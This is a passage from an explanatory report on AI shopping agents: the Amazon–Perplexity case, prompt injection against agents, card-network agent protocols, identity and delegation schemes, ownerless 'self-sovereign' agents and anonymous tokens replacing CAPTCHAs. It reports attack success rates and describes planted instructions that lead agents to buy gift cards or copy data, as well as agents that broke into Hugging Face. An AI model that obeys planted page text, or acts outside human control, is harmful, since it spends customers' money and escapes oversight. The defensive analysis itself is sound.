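On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Smith's opinion focuses on who accessed Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool. The panel concluded that the customer had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel found that this alone was not access. The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and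 that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, had raised a related worry in a brief to the court, since journalists and researchers also use tools that work through volunteers' accounts.

The panel was unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks he described. Only one of those risks involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

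Perplexity's win was narrow. The panel decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it never had to decide whether a customer's permission is enough. Smith writes that the ruling does not cover other kinds of claim, that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and that the answer might change if new evidence showed Perplexity had more control over the Assistant.

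Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that it relies more on contract law than on hacking law. In late September the case was back in the district court with no injunction in force, more than a year after Amazon's first warning.

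Contract law suits Amazon's complaint better, but it was customers who agreed to the Conditions of Use. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue them or close their accounts for using a browser it objects to.

### Muse and the location of the browser

On 20 September, the evening before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords, because they go into secure storage and the agent can use them without reading them. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block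 agents from Google and OpenAI.

Muse is easier to block than Comet because it browses from Meta's cloud servers. Meta may also be easier to sue, because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, and a company that runs the browser in its own data centre cannot make that argument. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, operators will have a legal reason to move their agents onto customers' computers, where sites have the most trouble recognising them.

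### When the agent obeys a web page

So far the agent has done what its user wanted. In a harder case, the customer is honest and the login is valid, but a prompt injection takes over the agent, a type of security failure that is older than the web.

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept its usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records gave the billing file's name as the place to save some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its authority on behalf of someone who lacked that authority.

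A shopping agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because its language model receives the customer's request and the text of the page in one stream, with nothing that reliably marks which words it should follow. If a product review contains an instruction to buy a gift card for a stranger, the model may treat that as part of its task.

The planted text can also be on a site other than the shop's. Browsers normally keep sites apart, so a script on a recipe blog cannot place an order at Amazon. But an agent that reads the blog and then shops at Amazon can follow an instruction planted in the blog. Amazon can scan its own reviews and product descriptions for suspicious text, but it won't see the blog.

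Better authentication would not catch the resulting order, because it would correctly establish who is making the request but not whose wishes the request reflects. The cookie is genuine, the request comes from the customer's home, and the card belongs to the customer. If the agent signs its requests, the signature is valid. If it carries a delegation credential, a signed statement that this customer authorised this agent, the statement is true. A code sent to the customer's phone proves only that the customer was present at login.

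### How often the attacks work

Published attack success rates vary widely with the agent and the attacker. When Anthropic previewed its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it reported that 123 test attacks across 29 scenarios succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a success rate of about 1% against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, for an automated attacker that could try many variations. Anthropic was testing its own product, although it had little to gain from publishing the first result.

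*WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) tested how often web agents start to follow a planted instruction and how often they finish the attacker's task. Agents started to follow the instruction in up to 86% of cases, but attackers fully reached their goals in at most 17%, often because the agents weren't capable enough to complete the task. Agents have become much more capable since then, so their limitations now offer less protection.

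An attack success rate of 1%, though low for a laboratory test, is high for a shop, because if attackers plant text where 50,000 shopping agents will read it, about 500 will act on it. The average may also understate the danger, since an attacker can test wordings in private and publish only the one that works. That wording might succeed far more than 1% of the time against identical copies of an agent.

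None of these tests measured attacks on real customers of a real shop, and Amazon's case didn't include such measurements either. Kaba's letter cites two 2025 reports about security flaws in Comet. One describes the browser opening an obvious phishing email and asking its user for bank login details. Neither excerpt in the letter gives a success rate.

### What a shop can do about risky actions

A shop that can't tell whether an agent has been hijacked can still limit what a hijacked agent could do. The right limits depend on the harm the shop wants to prevent.

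| What a hijacked agent might do | What could stop it | What this costs honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Send goods to a stranger | Approval by phone for each new address | An extra step when they send a gift |
| Buy gift cards | A low daily limit | Larger purchases have to wait or need approval |
| Change the account's email address | Asking for a second factor again | A short delay, on a rare occasion |
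| Copy the order history | An agent login that cannot open it | The agent can't look up which filters fit |
| Choose an overpriced seller | Little, since the order looks normal | |

A confirmation request has to go to a device that the agent doesn't control, such as the customer's phone, and state what the customer is approving. European payment rules already require banks to tie approval of an online payment to a specific amount and recipient. The customer has a fair chance of noticing an attack if the request reads "£200 gift card to an address you have never used", but not if it reads "Approve this order?"

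The main problem with asking customers to approve every order is that someone who has approved 99 correct orders will probably approve the hundredth without reading it. A shop could instead ask only about orders that involve a new address, a gift card or an unusually large amount. If one order in 20 meets these criteria, a customer who places 40 orders a year would get two requests, which is few enough to read. But an attacker who knows the criteria can place orders that don't trigger a request.

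Operators can ask the user for approval too, but a shop can't depend on it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared permission systems for agents. Some offer a fixed choice between allowing and denying an action, some let the user describe what is allowed in ordinary language, and others have an AI model predict it from the request. The systems that demand the least effort generally give the user the least control. A shop can't tell from a Comet or Muse order which kind of permission the user gave.

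Spending limits don't need the customer's attention. In the earlier example, if each of the 500 hijacked agents spent £400, customers would lose £200,000. With a limit of £50 a day, they would lose at most £25,000 on the first day. A shop can enforce a daily limit on its own, because all of a customer's orders there go through one account. The limit wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from copying the customer's address and order history, however, because that involves no spending.

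The bigger difficulty is applying a limit only to agents. Few customers would accept a cap of £50 a day on their own shopping, and the shop often can't tell which visitors are agents. It can still require phone approval for a new address, because that check can apply to customers and agents alike. For agents that don't identify themselves, it is therefore more practical to base rules on the action than on who is taking it.

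### A separate login for agents

A shop could also give agents their own login. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a demonstration website that does this. The customer chooses which data the agent may use. When the agent tries to log in, the site gives it a random 32-digit number as part of a check involving a separate authorisation service. The service sends the site the agent's group and how long its access lasts. The site then checks every request for data and refuses any that the customer hasn't allowed.

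An agent hijacked by planted text could not open the order history in such a session unless the customer had allowed it. The site could also end the agent's session without logging the customer out, which it cannot do when both use the same cookie.

The simulated purchase is a weak point in the demonstration because the agent fetches the customer's address, phone number and card details from the site and enters them in the order form. An instruction planted on another page could lead the agent to send those details elsewhere, even if every request to the shop followed the rules. A safer design would let the agent order with the saved card without reading its number.

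For agents to have separate logins, the shop has to build the system, the customer has to set the permissions, and the operator has to support a different login at each shop until a common standard exists. An agent that already has the customer's cookie can also bypass the separate login, and Perplexity would have a strong incentive to do so at Amazon. Shops that want agents to use separate logins will probably have to offer something in return, such as a promise not to refuse agents merely for being agents, or fewer interruptions than an unidentified visitor would get for the same purchase.

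## Tying an agent to the person it acts for

A separate login limits what an agent can do at one shop, but the customer has to set one up at every shop. Card payments already work across shops. A shop can sell to a customer it has never met because her bank knows who she is and approves the payment. If the shop cheats her, the bank can take the money back. Visa and Mastercard are extending this system to agents, and other designs would tie an agent to a person even when the agent isn't buying anything.

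### What happens behind a card payment

When a customer pays online, the shop sends her card details to its bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds.

If the customer disputes the payment, the issuer can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the acquirer, and the acquirer then takes it from the shop. A shop with too many chargebacks pays penalties and can lose the right to accept cards. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of shops whose acquirers have dropped them. Acquirers check it before accepting a new shop, and an entry normally stays on it for five years.

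Card payments come closer to passing all four tests than any other system so far. Banks identify their customers, judge them by their payment history, refuse bad payments and reverse wrong ones.

### Spammers and their banks

The card system has already proved useful against spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam containing nearly a billion links. They traced what spammers needed to sell pills, fake watches or pirated software, including domain names, web hosting and a bank to collect the money. To identify the banks, they placed more than 100 test orders and looked up which bank had collected each payment.

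Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised, and they were hard to replace. A spammer could register a new domain in minutes for a few dollars, but getting a new bank to process card payments took days or weeks and often required money up front. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payments were the best place to apply pressure, although they did not test this. *Priceless* (2012), by McCoy and colleagues, supported this conclusion by showing that when brand owners made test purchases and complained through the card networks, acquiring banks closed the sellers' accounts, and some spam businesses could not recover.

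This only partly applies to agents. The spammers were sellers, so they needed an acquirer, while an agent that shops needs only somebody's card. An agent that copies articles or guesses passwords doesn't pay anyone, so the card networks have no power over it. They do have power over companies that want their agents to shop, because a company that loses a network's approval could lose access to many shops at once.

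### An agent's purchase, step by step

Suppose Nora asks a shopping agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 in total. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay would handle the purchase in broadly the same way. Both build on Web Bot Auth, which agents use to sign their requests, as Lohe and Allen describe in *Securing agentic commerce*.

1. The agent's operator registers the agent with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, says that Mastercard verifies each agent before it may make payments.
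2. Nora lets the agent use her card. Under Agent Pay, the agent receives a token that stands in for the card number and works only for that agent.
3. The agent opens the ticket site and signs its request. The signature includes a tag that means "browsing" and a single-use nonce.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, finds the agent's key in the network's directory. It then checks the signature, the expiry time, the nonce and the tag.
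5. The agent chooses tickets and sends a new signed request with a tag that means "paying". At sites that have not adapted their checkout, a Mastercard agent can enter a one-time code in the ordinary card form.
6. The payment goes through the card network to Nora's bank, which approves or declines it.

The first step is the main difference from ordinary Web Bot Auth, which lets anyone with a domain publish a key. Here, Visa and Mastercard run the directories and decide who is in them. This gives a site more reason to trust the agent, and gives the card networks the kind of gatekeeping power that Cloudflare has over verified bots.

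The checks are also stricter. Cloudflare rejects a repeated nonce under these protocols, so a copy of a request that has already arrived should fail, even though Lohe and Allen's sample signature lasts an hour. The agent also signs the tag, so a thief can't turn a signature for browsing into one for payment.

The ticket site learns that the network has approved the agent and whether the agent intends to buy. According to Visa, the agent can also indicate whether the customer has an account with the merchant. Mastercard's version can include "purchase intent data", such as the basket's contents, a spending limit and the period when Nora's permission is valid. None of this information proves that the agent understood Nora correctly.

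### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent buys four tickets for $640, and the site delivers them by email. Nora then tells her bank that she never agreed to the purchase. Someone may have stolen her login to the agent, the agent may have made a mistake, or Nora may have approved the purchase and changed her mind.

| What happened | Who probably loses the $640 |
|---|---|
| A thief used Nora's agent account | Her bank, if Agent Pay follows the usual rules for tokens |
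| The agent misread her request or obeyed a prompt injection | Unsettled: Nora, the operator, the bank or the ticket site |
| Nora approved the purchase | Nora, if somebody can prove it |

The first row relies on Eco, a payments company, which says that Agent Pay follows the same liability rules as Mastercard's other token payments. Under those rules, the issuer bears fraud losses if the token was valid and the payment stayed within its limits, and customers can still ask for a chargeback. Eco is an outside company, so its summary is weaker evidence than Mastercard's own rules would be. For ordinary online card payments without extra authentication, the shop usually bears fraud losses.

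The second row is harder because Nora did authorise the agent to buy tickets. US law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a payment counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A bank could argue that Nora gave her agent at least apparent authority. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky".

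PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that existing US law provides no way to hold an AI wallet legally responsible for its mistakes. The appeals court in the Perplexity case looked for a person behind the agent, and Techdirt observes that the difficulty is working out which person.

A better record of Nora's instructions would help settle the dispute. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Mastercard's purchase intent data could supply the missing information, and the company has published a specification, Verifiable Intent, for recording it. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* lists Google, IBM and the payment processor Fiserv among the specification's supporters.

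How reliable such a record is depends on how it was made. If Nora confirmed "two tickets, $200" on her phone, the record is strong evidence that the agent exceeded her instructions. But if the agent wrote the record, it could have been confused or hijacked and written "four tickets, $640", and the record would count against Nora.

Even a perfect record of the spending limit would not settle some disputes. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, distinguishes authorisation to spend from authorisation to judge. If the agent had bought two $100 seats behind a pillar, it would have stayed within the limit but still chosen badly.

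### A signed statement of what the agent may do

Card networks cover only payments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general design, in which the user gives the agent a delegation credential, a signed statement that identifies the user and the agent and lists what the agent may do. By checking the credential, a site can confirm that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

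South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. People already use these standards to let, for example, a scheduling app read their calendar. South and colleagues add information about the agent and more detailed permissions. The credential can also state what an agent cannot do. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent can read text but not watch video. A medical portal with this information could prompt a person to review a recording that the agent would miss.

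In Nora's case, the credential might permit "two tickets, at most $200". The ticket site would check this before the sale and refuse the order for four, which is better than winning a dispute afterwards. The check works even if a prompt injection has taken over the agent, as long as the attacker can't change the credential.

The permission is hard to write because Nora is more likely to ask for "decent seats that aren't too expensive" than to list exact limits. South and colleagues propose translating such requests into fixed rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. If the translation sets a limit of $700, the site will accept the $640 order, and the credential will make it look as if Nora agreed. To prevent this, she would have to read the rules carefully before signing them.

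If the purchase still leads to a dispute, the site already has a link to Nora's digital identity and doesn't need to ask anyone else for it. But that identity may be only an email account. South and colleagues also allow stronger forms, such as a government-backed digital identity or a credential proving that the user is a real person. A site that needs only proof that the user is a real person could use an anonymous token instead.

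### Singling out one user behind a shared agent

Cloudflare's November 2026 paper starts from a problem for websites rather than users. Agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots browse from their operators' servers, so a site can recognise the agent but not the person using it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the paper lists 14 resulting problems, from disputed purchases to articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the advertisements.

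Cloudflare proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which a site should be able to recognise a user, serve them and hold them accountable through an agent as it could if they visited directly. The agent's operator should be accountable too, because an agent, unlike a person, can work in parallel and around the clock.

One tool that applies this rule is the Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user of an agent service and lets a site act against that user without refusing everyone else. In the earlier example of 500 people sharing an IP address, the site could block the attacker and let the other 499 in. Cloudflare is also experimenting with a standard header called Forwarded, which would carry information about the user along with the agent's request.

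A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, but how much privacy it gives depends on the input. If an operator hashed only Nora's email address, a ticket site could hash every address in its customer database and look for a match. Adding a key that only the operator knows to the input would prevent this. Adding the site's name as well would give Nora a different hash at each site, so sites could not combine their records of her, but they also could not warn one another about an abuser.

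For the disputed tickets, the site could use the code to check whether this was the account's first dispute or its sixth, and could block the account immediately. It would have to ask the operator to match the code to Nora's name, and might need a court order if the operator refused. The code alone would not show whether she approved the order.

The site also has to trust the operator to assign the codes honestly, because a dishonest operator could invent a new code for every visit. Even with an honest operator, a blocked user might get a new code by opening another account, which may take only a new email address. The Hashed User ID is therefore most useful when the operator is reputable and makes accounts fairly hard to get.

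### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield and colleagues describe a third design, which came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent's user, or another legal person responsible for it, would register it with an independent registry. The agent would get a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would reveal little on its own, but the registry could trace it to the person who registered the agent.

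The full name of the design is "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that a user has a different identifier at each site. If the registry did the same, the ticket site and Nora's pharmacy could not compare identifiers to discover that they had the same customer.

The registry would also keep a profile of the agent, which could include the AI model, the tests the model had undergone, the operator's name, the responsible person and what the agent is allowed to do. A site would choose how much to check. It might ignore identity when an agent reads a page, confirm that an identifier exists before a small purchase, and ask for proof of permission before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive information and release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

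The ticket site could therefore ask the registry, with the agent's permission, whether Nora had authorised a $640 purchase. To get her name, it would have to go through that legal process. Few companies would do so over $640, but a hospital would if an agent had destroyed its records. This design suits serious harm better than everyday disputes, for which a bank chargeback is much cheaper.

The four designs reveal different things to the site and are at different stages.

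| Design | What the ticket site sees | Who can identify Nora, and how | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | An approved agent, and possibly her spending limit | Her bank, as part of the dispute | Specifications published, and payment companies are adding support |
| Delegation credential | Her digital identity and the agent's permissions | The site, from the credential | Proposed, using login standards that are already common |
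| Hashed User ID | A code for her account | The operator, on request or under a court order | Available to Cloudflare's customers |
| Pseudonymous identifier | Proof that a responsible person is registered | The registry, after a legal process | Proposed |

The third column assumes that Nora hasn't given the site her name another way. A shop that ships a parcel usually has a name and address already, though a thief may have supplied false ones.

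### How much is in use

The card networks are the furthest along. Visa offers merchants and developers its rules and sample code in *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Cloudflare planned a setting that admits all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* describes Fiserv's work to add Agent Pay, but calls commerce by agents "nascent".

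Customers' reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that payment companies are racing to set standards while many shoppers hesitate to let agents spend their money. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm BCG, which Hadfield and colleagues cite, 81% of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping, but only 42% would let it do all their shopping in even one product category.

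Cloudflare also has its own payment product, cloudflare.pay, described in Roberts (2026), *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*. It gives users a permanent web address that they can assign to several agents, and a wallet of stablecoins, digital currency tied to the dollar. Users can set spending limits and a list of permitted shops, and can remain pseudonymous.

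The wider standard for delegation is still at the planning stage. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies but, Rijo notes, did not name its members. Until such a standard exists, a site that wants to know who is behind an agent depends on what each operator chooses to reveal.

### Copies, helpers and mergers

Many agents split their work among helpers. Suppose Nora's agent makes ten copies of itself to search for tickets, and each carries a credential that permits $200 of spending. If each copy buys tickets at a different site, Nora could pay $2,000, although the order at each site would be within the limit.

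The card system can prevent this because all ten payments go to the same bank. If the bank or network applies the $200 limit to the token as a whole, it will approve the first purchase and decline the other nine. A delegation credential needs a similar shared counter, or the $200 has to be divided among the copies in advance.

Helpers also need narrower permissions than the agent that created them. A helper that compares seating plans doesn't need to be able to pay. But login standards such as OAuth were designed mainly for one person authorising one app. They offer no settled way to reduce permissions at each step when an agent passes a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third.

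Copies are less of a problem for identifying the responsible person. Ten copies of Nora's agent can share her Hashed User ID, so a registry can link all ten to her, whichever one bought the tickets. This is a good reason to attach a record of misconduct to the user or operator as well as the software, which can copy itself in seconds.

Merged agents are harder to tie to one person. If Nora and her flatmate combine their agents into one that manages the household, either of them might be responsible for a purchase. Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity system must track an agent's ancestry and its permissions over time, but they don't describe how. A site could require one responsible person for each action, even if the agent serves several people. That would suit a household better than an office, where an agent may take instructions from a team whose members have different permissions.

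### Stolen credentials

If a thief gets into Nora's agent account, the agent's signature will be valid, the token will work, and the Hashed User ID or number plate will lead to Nora, so all four designs will identify the victim. To find the thief, the operator would need other evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. A legal process that identifies someone this way should therefore give that person a chance to show that someone else controlled the agent.

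Card tokens do limit the damage. According to Eco, Nora can cancel one agent's access in her bank's app without affecting her card or her other agents. Since the token also identifies the agent, Mastercard can notice if one agent causes an unusual number of disputes. That pattern might reveal a fault or theft that affects thousands of customers but that no single bank would see alone.

Stealing the operator's signing key would be more serious in one respect, because the thief could pose as an approved agent at every participating shop. The thief would still need customers' payment tokens to charge their cards. The network could remove the key from its directory, but saved copies would delay the effect, as with other Web Bot Auth keys.

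### What people lose if every agent needs a name

A delegation credential that identifies Nora to a ticket site could also identify her to every newspaper, clinic and political group whose pages her agent reads. She could read most of those pages herself without giving her name.

In *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) object for this reason to the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make anyone who visits a website with automated software identify themselves and state their purpose. More than 300 media representatives lobbied for it in September 2026 because AI companies were copying their articles. Bailey and Vartanian agree that the harm is real, but argue that the bill would also obstruct journalists, researchers and archivists. They cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used automated collection to analyse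 more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior US government employees. An official who could see which newspaper was downloading the files would have had early warning of the investigation.

Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more identification only as the stakes rise, much as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. On the web, agents could read public pages anonymously but would have to identify a responsible person before renting AI chips. This would not satisfy publishers, who object to agents reading their pages. Limiting how fast unidentified agents may fetch pages would partly address this objection and would intrude less on privacy than requiring identification.

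A registry creates a separate risk, because it would record who each agent belongs to and perhaps which sites had looked it up. A break-in or an improper government demand could expose millions of people at once. Splitting the data among several holders would reduce this risk but would also slow legitimate investigations.

### Agents with no person behind them

All these designs assume somebody is responsible for the agent. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects some agents will soon have no human owner. He calls them "self-sovereign", a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Such an agent would choose its own goals, pay for its own computing, move between providers and adapt to changing conditions.

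The agents that broke into Hugging Face still ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off, so they were not self-sovereign. Ball thinks today's best models may already be able to operate independently. He says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents. His prediction that self-sovereign agents are inevitable is a judgement, and he doesn't know how many there will be or how many will commit crimes.

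Ball nevertheless opposes a complete ban. Agents need money for computing power, he argues, and if the law bars them all from honest work, those that survive will have to earn it through crime. He compares this to how the War on Drugs worsened the drug trade. He would instead give each agent a permanent identifier and let it work and trade as long as it obeyed the law. If an agent committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and authorities would freeze its assets.

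Ball would still restrict some activities. For instance, self-sovereign agents might not be allowed to buy houses or operate bulldozers, and nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. He thinks people should still be able to speak anonymously online. He concedes that hardly anyone is working on such a system and that the United States may not be able to build it.

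The plan depends on making a bad record hard to escape. An agent with a bad record could copy itself and register the copy as a newcomer. One of Ball's suggestions is to attach the record to the model, so that enough crimes by some copies would shut out every self-sovereign copy. That would make escape harder, but it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong, and an agent could modify its model to look like a different one. A large deposit that the agent would forfeit for breaking the rules might work better, because each new copy would have to pay its own.

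Legal personhood would go further than registration by letting people sue an agent directly, as they can sue a company. Hadfield and colleagues mention a bill in Argentina and a proposal in Delaware for companies that AI agents would run. They doubt that personhood is necessary, since existing law can hold the people and companies behind agents responsible, and they warn that owners could use it to shift their liability onto an agent with no money. That objection is strong, but it applies only to agents that have owners.

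Hadfield and colleagues share Ball's concern about exclusion. If banks refuse agents altogether, agents may turn to cryptocurrencies, which people can use without identification and which don't allow chargebacks. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly asks for it. This could keep ordinary agents within the banking system, but it wouldn't restrain an agent if its makers skipped the training or somebody later retrained it.

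Some cryptocurrency is within reach of enforcement. The companies behind the largest stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, and have done so at the request of police. Other currencies, such as Bitcoin, have no company that can do this.

Restricting access to computing power may work better, since a self-sovereign agent has to keep paying for it whatever currency it uses. If the main cloud companies required a responsible person or a registered identifier for large rentals, they could cut off an agent much as acquirers cut off spammers. But computing is probably less concentrated than the spammers' payments were, and Ball expects groups of agents to spread across dozens of providers. Agents that run on hijacked computers would not need to pay a provider.

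## Anonymous tokens as a replacement for CAPTCHAs

Sites often don't need to know who their visitors are. A ticket shop, for example, may only need to stop each visitor from making thousands of requests, and many sites have used CAPTCHAs for that. Several browser makers now want to replace them with anonymous tokens, which would let a site limit each visitor's requests without identifying them.

### What CAPTCHAs test

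A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a computer can check but, in theory, only a person can solve, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photos that contain a bus. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Each puzzle takes a person several seconds, so CAPTCHAs also slow down anyone who wants to send a lot of requests. They never stopped abusers who were willing to pay people to solve them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found that solving services charged about $1 per thousand puzzles.

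Software can now solve CAPTCHAs. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer trained an image-recognition model that solved every Google picture puzzle they gave it. General-purpose AI models were less reliable in 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Later that year, the company Roundtable tested three newer models on Google's puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%.

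Even a 40% success rate is enough for a bot that can try again, since it has a 92% chance of solving at least one of five puzzles. Models have also improved a lot since those tests. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in June that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, though it gave no figures. That fits Fayolle and colleagues' tests, in which two agents got past Cloudflare's Turnstile.

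### Limiting visitors instead of testing them

A harder CAPTCHA wouldn't help much, because sites now welcome some agents and want to keep out some people, such as those paid to post fake reviews. Manic (2026) points out in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites never before had to separate whether a visitor is a person from whether an agent is allowed.

Mozilla's proposal relies on limiting how much each visitor can do. Bots do much of their damage by working at a scale that people can't match, for example by posting thousands of spam comments or trying thousands of stolen passwords, so a site that could enforce this limit on every visitor would not need to know whether the visitor was a person.

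An abuser can evade a limit by posing as many visitors, which is known as a Sybil attack. A limit therefore has to depend on something that is hard to get in bulk. Mozilla suggests phone numbers, paid subscriptions and accounts in good standing. A site has no record of these for a first-time visitor, but other sites do.

### How PACT works

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge and with the shopping platform Shopify. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, describes the design in more detail.

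Suppose Nora has subscribed to a newspaper for years. She now visits a ticket site for the first time, through a VPN that hides her IP address.

1. While Nora is logged in to the newspaper's site, it gives her browser a few endorsements, which are anonymous tokens that vouch for her. A site that does this is called an anchor.
2. The ticket site asks her browser for a credential. The browser doesn't have one yet, so it checks which anchors the ticket site trusts and finds the newspaper among them.
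3. The browser redeems an endorsement. The ticket site learns that one of its trusted anchors has vouched for this visitor, but not which one. It records a random serial number from the endorsement so that nobody can redeem it there again.
4. The ticket site gives the browser a credential with a starting balance, such as 100 requests.
5. The browser presents the credential with later requests. The site learns only whether the balance is high enough, and returns a replacement with a higher or lower balance.

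The party that issues and checks credentials is called a moderator. It can be the ticket site itself or a service that many sites share. With a shared moderator, good behaviour on one site improves Nora's access to all of them, and bad behaviour reduces it.

Nora's agent can also present her credentials. If it floods the ticket site with requests, her balance falls, so she has a reason to supervise it. PACT proves only that somebody the site trusts has vouched for the holder, although TechRadar calls it a "personhood" token. The credential doesn't show whether Nora or her agent is visiting. That would not satisfy Amazon, which wants shopping agents to identify themselves. Agents could instead get endorsements from separate anchors, such as their operators, and sites could then treat them differently from people.

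### Signing a number without seeing it

The newspaper must not be able to recognise its endorsement at the ticket site, even if the two companies compare records. A standard way to do this is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. The signer signs a number without seeing it, as if signing a sheet of paper through a carbon-lined envelope.

The simplest version uses RSA, a widely used signature system. The signer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To sign a number *m*, it raises *m* to the power *d*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder ("mod *n*"). Anyone can reverse this with *e*, but only the signer can do it with *d*. To get a blind signature:

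1. The browser picks a random serial number *m* and a random blinding factor *r*. It sends the signer *m* × *rᵉ* mod *n*.
2. The signer raises this to the power *d*. The powers *e* and *d* cancel out on *r*, so the result is *mᵈ* × *r* mod *n*.
3. The browser divides by *r*, which leaves *mᵈ* mod *n*, an ordinary signature on *m*.

Here is an example with small numbers, where *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The browser picks the serial number 5 and the blinding factor 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7, to the signer. The signer computes 7⁷ mod 33, which is 28, and sends that back. The browser divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. A site can check the signature by computing 14³, which is 2,744, and confirming that dividing it by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the serial number.

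The signer sees only 7 and 28, and the site sees only 5 and 14. Combining their records doesn't help them link 5 to 7, because a browser with the serial number 4 and the blinding factor 10 would also have sent 7. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, and any serial number could have produced any request.

PACT's endorsements don't use this RSA scheme. A site checks an RSA signature with a particular signer's public key, so the ticket site would learn that Nora reads that newspaper. If the anchor were a clinic or a political party, the signature could reveal something much more sensitive. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes two alternatives.

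In the first, called Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Token, the anchor still signs a serial number blindly, but uses different mathematics (elliptic curves). The browser then proves that the signature matches one of the keys on the site's list, without revealing which. The second, Longfellow, works with documents that people may already have, such as digital driving licences. The browser proves that it holds a valid document from an accepted issuer without revealing any of the document's contents.

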